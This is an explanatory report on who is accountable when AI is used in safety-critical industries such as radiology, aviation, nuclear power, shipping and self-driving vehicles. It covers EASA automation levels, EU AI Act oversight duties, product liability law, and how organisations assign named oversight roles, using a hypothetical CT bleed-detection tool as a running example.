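# Who is answerable when AI is used in safety-critical industries, and how training supports human oversight

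## Background: AI, safety-critical work and the meaning of accountability

A safety-critical industry is one in which a wrong decision or a failed system can cause death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Hospitals, airlines, railways, nuclear sites and chemical plants all qualify. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly wider definition that covers damage to equipment and property, and also includes construction and space flight.

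Organisations in these industries have long used licences, written procedures, named managers and accident investigations to settle who must do what and who answers when something goes wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) is difficult to fit into these arrangements. An AI system can inform a decision or make it, but it cannot lose a licence, stand trial or pay damages, so a person or organisation has to answer for the result. The hard part is working out who that is and whether they could have prevented the harm.

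As late as 2023, there was little direct evidence on how people and AI work together in safety-critical industries. Bach and colleagues searched two databases for empirical studies, published from 2011 to April 2023, in which the intended users of an AI system worked with it in such an industry. Of the 481 articles they found, 13 met the criteria.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

Medical imaging has a great many AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medical device, publishes a list of devices that contain AI. In December 2025 the list had more than 1,300 entries, 1,039 of them for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). By 4 September 2026 it had 1,614, by the count in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). (An entry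 means that a company may sell the device. It is no measure of how many hospitals use it.)

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of an air traffic planning tool called SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will build up and recommend changes before aircraft leave. FAA staff review every recommendation, and managers at each control facility may reject it, according to an agency statement in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But it changes the traffic that controllers handle, and their union said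 in a statement carried in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool.

Airlines also use software to catch faults early. Airbus's Airman system monitors the health of an aircraft, sends warnings to the ground and lists troubleshooting steps in order of how likely they are to work. It had more than a hundred customers when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* in 2023.

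SMART and Airman give advice, and nothing changes until a person acts on it. Driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, take actions themselves. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes systems by who carries out the decision. With an advisory system, the user makes the decision and performs every action, whereas a more automated system can select an action and perform it without waiting for anyone.

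### An AI tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans

Whether a system advises or acts can depend less on the product than on how its buyer sets it up. A hospital example shows this, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to illustrate a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

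A patient comes into an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head (a set of cross-sectional X-ray images). An AI tool that the hospital bought from a vendor analyses the scan, highlights any suspect region and gives a probability that the patient has an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). If the probability exceeds a threshold, the tool flags the scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, reads the scan and reports a diagnosis, and the emergency doctors treat the patient based on that diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

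The tool can miss a bleed or flag a scan that has none, and changing its threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 scans, 100 show bleeding. The tool catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900. This produces 95 correct flags and 95 false ones, so half the flags the radiologist sees are wrong. The radiologist gets no warning about the 5 remaining scans that show bleeding.

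So far the tool only advises. If the hospital also lets it move flagged scans to the top of the reading list, the radiologist still makes each diagnosis, but the tool now sets the order in which scans are read. A patient whose bleed it missed may then wait longer than they would have without the tool. Gaube and colleagues note that human involvement could be minimal under fully automated triage.

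A good many people's decisions go into what happens to that patient:

- The developers choose the training scans, and specialists label them as showing a bleed or not.
- The vendor (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, which calls the hospital the "deployer") states what the tool is for, sells it and issues updates.
- The regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough to allow the sale.
- Hospital executives decide to buy the tool, and how much to spend on staff and training to go with it.
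- IT staff connect it to the image archive and decide where on the screen a flag appears.
- The head of radiology decides how the tool fits into the department's protocols and how long a radiologist has for each scan.
- The senior radiologist and the safety officer decide which cases and which trends to look into.
- The radiologist decides what the scan shows.
- The emergency doctor decides what to do about it.

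Gaube and colleagues arrange the people involved in layers, from staff up through management, organisations and regulators to the government, which writes the rules. They follow a model that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised for analysing accidents. Decisions in the upper layers limit what people lower down can do. For example, if the executives bought the tool to get more scans read per hour, the radiologist has less time to disagree with it.

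### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task properly, and one person can delegate it to another. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it stays with whoever delegated the task. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty.

Not everyone defines the words this way. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, warns that the meanings of these words vary across languages and cultures. The OECD uses "responsibility" for, among other things, a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and its idea of accountability includes acting to improve future outcomes. The rule that one can delegate responsibility but not accountability comes from safety management, and aviation has an especially clear form of it. Under guidance from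 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, each operator has an "accountable executive" with ultimate authority over safe operation and control of the money and staff it requires.

Gallagher's *Back to basics* (2026) describes a case in which responsibility, authority and accountability fall to different people. Gallagher is an insurance broker, and its airline clients had reported confusion about this distinction. In the case, an airline hires a quality manager to audit its ground operations. The director of ground operations refuses to allow any audits because the department is "not ready yet", and the quality director, the manager's boss, backs the refusal. The manager is still responsible for the audits but no longer has the authority to carry them out. The quality director can be held to account for the failure, while ultimate accountability for safety remains with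 the accountable executive, who may never have heard of the dispute.

Gallagher's case does not involve an accident, but suppose a loading error that an audit would have caught later injured a passenger. The passenger would most likely sue the airline, so liability would fall on a company, while the person whose job was to find the error had tried to do that job and been refused.

The manager lacked authority, the power to make the decision. A person who oversees AI can lack it too. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. In the CT case, a safety officer would be in much the same position as the quality manager if they could see the tool's accuracy falling but had no power to switch it off.

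### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI use a set of stock phrases to describe the human's role. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, take them from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or act on each AI output before it takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial, where a researcher confirms each selection. The CT tool works this way if nobody treats a patient until a radiologist has read the scan.

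With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In a drug trial, software might process reports of non-serious side effects and pass only the ones it cannot handle to a person. For CT scans, a tool might sort the reading list while a radiologist monitors the order and can move a scan up.

A human in command has authority over the system as a whole and can decide what it is for, whether to use it and when to stop. In the hospital, that would be the medical director, or whoever can withdraw the tool from service. Kandikatla and Radeljić make this slightly less clear by using the example of a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks, which looks a lot like being in the loop. Elsewhere they tie command to governance and the system's objectives, which is the more useful meaning. Command in this sense is also compatible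 with either of the other arrangements, since a hospital can have a radiologist in the loop and a director in command.

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching human oversight to the risk, with a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. They concede that human review takes time, which may matter in an emergency. Delay adds to the risk for a patient with a bleed in the brain, so a high-stakes task does not automatically need a person to approve every step.

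Human oversight means deliberate monitoring of an AI system, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues stress that the monitoring must be deliberate, which means an organisation has to assign the role to particular people and train them for it. A radiologist who uses an AI tool, for example, becomes its overseer only when the hospital gives them that job.

### EASA's levels

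Aviation regulators use a finer scale. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels of AI, ranked by the AI's relationship to the human user. EASA's 2024 guidance splits the upper three into sub-levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Every decision |
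| 1A: augmentation; 1B: assistance in choosing decisions and actions | Supports the user in taking in information (1A) or in choosing what to do (1B) | Taking every decision and performing every action |
| 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | Can select and carry out actions automatically | Full oversight, with the power to override at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Monitoring from a distance |
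| 3B: unsupervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | No part in the operation |

EASA wrote the scale for aircraft and air traffic, but it fits the CT tool reasonably well. Highlighting a suspect region is Level 1A, proposing a diagnosis would be Level 1B, and reordering the queue under a radiologist's supervision is Level 2.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for accountability. According to the 2024 guidance, accountability at Levels 1 and 2 works as it does today, and the user at Level 2 "consistently remains accountable for the operations". EASA left Level 3 for later because giving the AI full authority might change who is accountable. In June 2026 it published proposed guidance on Level 3, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A blog summary of the proposal,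 *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two substitutes for continuous supervision: a person who intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and a separate automated system that monitors in the human's place.

The claim that nothing changes at Level 2 is open to doubt. A controller who used to answer only for their own decisions now also answers for the software's, on the assumption that they could have overridden it. Whether they could have done so in the seconds available depends on conditions in the control room, which the Level 2 label doesn't describe. EASA seems aware of this, since one question it suggests regulators ask applicants is whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

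### Why learned behaviour strains older safety practice

Engineers traditionally justify aviation software by tracing each requirement to a piece of design, the design to code, and the code to a test showing that it does what the requirement demands. This works because somebody wrote the behaviour down. The CT tool's developers instead feed a model thousands of labelled scans and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels, without writing down what a bleed looks like. The behaviour is then contained in the data, as EASA's roadmap puts it. This makes it hard to link back to requirements, and incomplete or incorrect data can distort it. If the training set held few scans of children, the tool may do badly on children with no errors in the code.

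EASA's proposed remedy is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. The method is still new, and in its 2024 guidance EASA said it would at first keep models trained on labelled examples out of the most critical functions and limit models trained without labels to much less critical ones.

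Errors are also hard to foresee. A trained model can be deterministic, giving the same output each time for the same scan, and still be unpredictable, because its output for a new scan depends on how that scan relates to the training data. EASA's roadmap separates determinism from predictability for this reason. Testing the tool on 10,000 scans gives an estimate of how often it fails, but may give little idea of which patients' scans it will get wrong.

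An AI system's performance can also drift, or change after the system has gone into use. Bach and colleagues point out that the accuracy of AI systems often changes over their life cycle. A hospital might buy a new scanner or start to receive older patients, so that its scans no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. If the tool in the invented figures above slipped from catching 95% of bleeds to catching 90%, it would miss ten patients in 2,000 scans instead of five. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time would have little chance of noticing, but a safety officer who compares the tool's flags with final diagnoses over several months might notice.

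A human check can end up replacing engineering evidence. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but that a tool people rely on without such verification should be qualified in proportion to the risk. A radiologist who reads every scan as though the tool did not exist provides that verification. But a radiologist may skim the unflagged scans because the tool is usually right about them. This is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, against other available evidence. The hospital is then relying on the tool's accuracy, whether or not anyone has tested it on patients like the hospital's own.

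## What the law requires of makers, operators and staff

A hospital that comes to rely on its CT tool in this way has the same duties to patients and staff as it had before buying it. Safety law places the duty to control a risk on a particular organisation or person, the "duty holder", such as an employer or a nuclear site licensee. The duty holder can buy help with the work, but the duty does not pass to the seller.

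### Duties that stay with the employer

In the US, for example, the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. According to an article on AI in manufacturing in the National Law Review, an employer cannot hand this duty to a vendor or an algorithm. If a factory installs cameras to stop a press when a worker reaches into it, and the cameras miss a hand, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, would bring its case against the factory. The factory might recover money from the camera company under their contract, but that would not change the violation.

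OSHA has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, so its older standards apply, and many of them require human action or a physical safeguard. A camera can supplement the physical guard on a machine but cannot replace it. Forklift drivers still need training, evaluation and certification, even if the truck brakes for pedestrians automatically. People must still inspect the procedures for cutting a machine's power before repairs, and those procedures must cover AI-driven machinery too. The article also gives lawyers' advice that employers should decide who reviews each alert and how fast, test the system again after a change of layout, and let people decide whether to stop or restart work. OSHA has no rule on how quickly anyone must respond to an AI system's alert.

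Nuclear regulation follows the same principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles give the licensee prime responsibility for safety throughout the life of a plant, and the licensee may not delegate it. (This is accountability in the sense defined above, although the principles use the other word.)

The rule establishes who answers to the regulator, but it doesn't cover what a factory or hospital should do with an AI system from day to day. The European Union has tried to set that out in its AI Act.

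### What the AI Act requires of providers

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes the supply of electricity and water. The CT tool is a medical device, so it qualifies as high-risk under Annex I.

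Article 14 deals with human oversight and is addressed to the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and must supply it in a way that enables the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
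- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build a measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the CT vendor might have its software display the probability beside each highlighted region and specify that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan.

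The provider must also write instructions that state the tool's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups of patients. If the provider knows that the tool does badly on children, the hospital should be able to read that before using it on a child. The system must record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what it did.

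Article 14 sets a specific checking procedure for only one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act does not require a second reader for a CT scan that the tool has wrongly left unflagged, though the mistake could kill the patient.

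### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It is free to decide how to organise its staff for this. If the hospital controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also tell its workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system in the workplace.

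The hospital then has to monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If the tool directly or indirectly leads to a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, the hospital must inform the vendor immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

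Once the clinical safety officer has evidence that the tool misses twice as many bleeds as before, the hospital probably has a legal duty to switch it off. An officer who can only write a memo doesn't have the "authority" that Article 26 requires.

The vendor and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A patient may take longer than that to learn that a scan was misread, and by then a hospital that kept to the minimum would have deleted the record of what the tool displayed. Laws on medical records may require longer storage, but they don't necessarily cover a vendor's logs.

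The Act treats any organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a deployer, as its new provider. Changing the purpose for which the system was assessed can count as a substantial modification. Suppose the vendor sells the CT tool only to highlight suspect regions, and the hospital's IT staff connect it to the reading list so that flagged scans move to the top. The hospital may then take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

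A large company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### AI literacy before and after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 is much weaker than Article 26 but broader, because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025 it obliged them to see to it, "to their best extent", that their employees and anyone else operating AI for them had enough AI literacy. AI literacy here means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

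Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble, the wording changed because the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) takes the new duty to mean documenting training and awareness programmes, but not certifying that any individual is competent.

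The old wording, "to their best extent", already left room for failure. For safety-critical work, the change matters mainly because the same regulation postponed Article 26, which separately requires competence and training. Until the new dates arrive, a hospital's only duty under the AI Act to train its radiologists for the CT tool comes from the softened Article 4.

### The new dates, and the products outside the main rules

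The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the preamble, they were postponed because of delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

| Where the AI is used | Place in the Act | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
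|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B, since the amendment | Not directly; the Commission can set AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |
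| Cars, trains, marine equipment, unmanned aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; sector law governs |

A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that installs the CT tool in July 2028 might therefore never come under Article 26 for that tool, as long as the vendor's updates stay minor.

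The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. According to the preamble, software meant solely for efficiency, convenience or performance does not have a safety function, which gives vendors some reason to describe their products as ways to save money. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers health and safety, so a power company's load-balancing software could count even if its vendor describes it that way.

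Cars, trains and aircraft are outside the main rules because they already have demanding approval systems of their own. Authorities approve a type of car or train before it enters service, and the EU chose to feed AI requirements into those procedures instead of adding a second one. (The aviation entry in Section B names only unmanned aircraft. Crewed aircraft come under the aviation regulation itself, which is where EASA's levels fit.)

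The AI Act is only loosely connected to these sector laws. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components for cars, for instance, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 14 on designing for oversight. It has no such duty for Section 3, which contains Article 26. Whether a railway must give its overseers authority and support therefore depends on railway law, employment law and its own safety management.

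### Who compensates the injured person

Authorities enforce the AI Act through fines and orders, which do not compensate a patient whose bleed went undetected. Compensation comes from other laws, and the main new one is the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853).

The Directive keeps liability without fault. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Directive treats software as a product however the maker supplies it, including as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A maker that still controls its software can no longer argue that a defect arose only after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary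 safety update, caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed bleed may not show that the CT tool is defective. If the vendor stated that the tool catches 95% of bleeds, and it does, the missed bleed may be one of the expected 5%, and the vendor will argue that the tool worked as described. A patient would have a better case if the tool missed a much larger share of bleeds in children than in adults and the instructions didn't mention this.

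The patient doesn't have the evidence to prove this, so the Directive lets courts order the maker to disclose it once the claim looks plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product defective. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, the court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm that occurred. From August 2028, a patient who showed that the CT tool's design did not meet Article 14 of the AI Act might therefore not have to prove the defect any other way. No court has ruled on this, because neither law applies yet.

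If a defect in the tool also caused the harm, the Directive doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient just because a radiologist read the scan too. The manufacturer will probably still point to the radiologist's role, and it may try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter more for AI than for most products, because the errors of learned systems are hard to foresee. The Directive lets countries depart from it within limits. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. The same missed bleed could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

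The Directive does not make the hospital a manufacturer. Someone seeking compensation from the hospital, perhaps because it gave radiologists four minutes per scan, generally has to prove fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier by providing for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which leaves these claims to each country's own law. The EU therefore has a new compensation law for makers but not for the organisations that use their products.

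### How far the Directive has got

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no visible progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

Germany has since published its new product liability act, on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes a late change that lets courts order disclosure not only from the defendant but also from third parties such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities. Presumably a hospital that holds a CT tool's logs could also be ordered to disclose them.

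Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a post on a small business blog, reports that Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament.

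This matters to claimants because a private person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Where no national law implements the Directive, courts must interpret existing rules in line with it as far as they can, and otherwise the 1985 rules continue to apply. The 1985 rules also continue to apply to every product that was on the market before 9 December 2026, so they will still cover most of the AI now in hospitals.

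The UK is further behind. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

### The clinician, the ship's master and the authorised company

These laws concern organisations. The person at the controls also has duties, and the law places them very differently from one industry to another.

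In medicine, the treating clinician normally answers for the clinical decision. If a radiologist's diagnosis is wrong, negligence law in most countries asks whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have made the same mistake. The tool's output is one more piece of evidence that the radiologist should weigh. The hospital or its insurer often pays, but the radiologist's conduct is still what the court examines. (How courts have dealt with such cases comes later.)

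AI can change what counts as reasonable. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when an AI capability is so well validated, accessible and integrated into care that a doctor can reasonably be expected to consider it. The term is meant for analysing cases and does not describe current law. If courts reasoned this way, a radiologist could be blamed both for following a tool that was wrong and for ignoring one that was right, despite having no say in which tool the hospital bought or where its threshold was set.

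At sea, the master has overall responsibility for the ship, and regulators have kept this rule for ships with nobody aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

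Under the MASS Code, the master keeps overall responsibility "at all times – even if not on board the ship", according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be aboard when crew or other people are on the ship. The code allows but does not require national authorities to consider the existing international standards for seafarers for the training of people in the remote centre. It leaves open how well standards written for a ship's bridge suit someone watching a screen on land.

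The trade publication gCaptain stresses that the master must be more than a name on a document. The code does not determine civil or criminal liability after a collision, according to Leite Neves da Luz in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. It also sets goals rather than prescribing technology, and leaves engineers to show that a system meets those goals. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a marine engineering institute, gives a difficult example in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026). A ship must go into a safe fallback state when conditions exceed those it was designed for, but someone has to define that limit, work out how the ship will detect that it is approaching it, and produce evidence that the fallback is safe. A master on shore depends on this work but may not have done any of it.

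Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in a self-driving vehicle is not responsible for how it drives. To have a vehicle authorised as self-driving, a company must put itself forward as the "authorised self-driving entity" and show that it is of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and the government's safety principles must be designed to make such vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

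While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company, which may face fines or lose its authorisation. The user-in-charge is still answerable for matters such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. They must also be fit to take over, because the vehicle can issue a "transition demand". The system has to give them enough time to respond, and their immunity ends when that time runs out. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for looking after the vehicle. Companies commit a crime if they give the regulator false safety information or withhold safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

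A person hit by the car doesn't have to work out who was at fault. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays first and may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, who could be the manufacturer.

The authorisation scheme is not yet fully in force, and in 2025 the government gave the second half of 2027 as its target. In theory it suits the problem of oversight better than the other two arrangements, because it doesn't hold people accountable for watching a machine they have been told they needn't watch. But it requires a clear division between when the system is driving and when the person is. Driving allows this, at least in principle, but diagnosis mostly doesn't, because the radiologist reads the same scan that the tool analyses and both may contribute to the final report. A comparable law for hospitals would have to authorise a vendor to clear certain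 scans alone and hold the vendor responsible for every bleed missed in them. A driver who only uses assistance features such as lane-keeping also gets no immunity under the 2024 act, and is in much the same position as the radiologist.

### Where the law is weak

The IMO code and Article 26 both depend on a capable person in a position to step in. A hospital can show fairly easily that it has assigned one, with a list of names, certificates from a two-hour course, a job description that mentions the power to override, and a log with a radiologist's approval beside every scan. These records don't show whether the radiologist would have caught a bleed that the tool missed.

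The Act gives an inspector little to rely on beyond such documents. It defines more than 60 terms, from "AI system" to "floating-point operation", but not "human oversight" or "competence". Providers must declare how accurate the system is, but nobody has to declare how accurate the system and its overseer are together, which is what matters to the patient. Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not always prevent it.

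Routine monitoring may not show whether radiologists are still catching the tool's mistakes. In the invented example, the tool misses 5 bleeds in every 2,000 scans, which gives the radiologists only five chances to correct it. If they caught four of the five when reading carefully and two after coming to trust the tool, the hospital would see one missed bleed in the first case and three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To find out whether the radiologists had become less careful, the hospital would have to slip old scans with known answers into the reading list or have a second radiologist re-read a large sample of unflagged scans. Airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. Article 26 does not explicitly require such a test.

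Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, describe how they will implement human oversight, and notify the authorities of the results. But it applies only to Annex III systems and exempts critical infrastructure, so neither the CT tool nor software that protects a power grid needs such an assessment. Even where it applies, it does not require evidence that the oversight works.

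Arguably, the law already demands more than paperwork. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", and a regulator or court could hold that a system does not allow effective oversight if people routinely fail to correct it. "Necessary competence" could likewise mean the competence to catch the errors that matter. Tambone and colleagues argue for something similar in medicine, where they want overseers to have real expertise and independent judgement, not merely to be present. Their paper is conceptual, however, and offers no test that a hospital could pass or fail. Technical standards might supply one, but delays to those standards are part of the reason the EU postponed the rules.

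## How organisations assign responsibility to named people

Until those standards exist, each hospital has to decide which jobs Article 26 requires in its radiology department and who should hold them. It can borrow from airlines, nuclear sites and the English health service, which all had to turn general safety duties into specific jobs long before they bought any AI.

### The accountable manager, the intelligent customer and the clinical safety officer

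European aviation rules call the accountable executive described earlier the "accountable manager". Because this person controls the money, they can't blame a safety failure on someone else's budget. The airline also nominates managers for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and the upkeep of its aircraft. The head of a large airline relies on these managers to report problems, but in Gallagher's case of the blocked audits, one of them caused the problem.

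In the nuclear industry, contractors often know more about the equipment than the operator does. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects the operator, as site licensee, to be an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge to specify what it needs, judge what it receives and understand how the product might fail. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the skills to do this for AI are currently limited in the nuclear sector. This expectation applies to the organisation, so the licensee still has to decide which of its engineers must understand the AI.

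In the English health service, two standards on clinical risk require organisations to name a clinical safety officer for digital products. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. The CT tool should therefore have two officers, one at the vendor and one at the hospital. The hospital's officer makes sure that staff identify the ways the tool could harm a patient, record them in a hazard log and control them.

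Health bodies must "have regard to" these standards, which means they must consider them but may depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025 and extended to IT suppliers from February 2026. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the 2018 versions still apply on the old terms, and only future revisions are likely to use the new powers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who said that the standards lacked rules on AI governance and that the existing checks on compliance were too weak.

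HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, found in a 2026 investigation of electronic prescribing that safety officers may lack the resources to manage the risks, and that hospital trusts interpret the role differently. The investigation did not cover AI, but a hospital that gives its safety officer too little time for prescribing software is unlikely to give the officer more for a CT tool.

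### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues first describe the work that needs doing, then turn to job titles. Their framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. For the CT tool, the task layer contains everything that goes into reading a scan, including the tool, the radiologist, the image archive and the department's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor this work and can change it, along with the software, time and rules they have for doing so. One person can have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who reads scans with the tool and has the job of overriding it when it is wrong.

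Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer into at least three parts:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The radiologist can ignore or override a flag, or stop displaying the tool's output.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns over many scans. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review the figures every week or month, and can restrict the tool, suspend it or require retraining.
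- Compliance oversight deals with regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer can insist that the vendor retrain the model, and a regulator can withdraw its approval.

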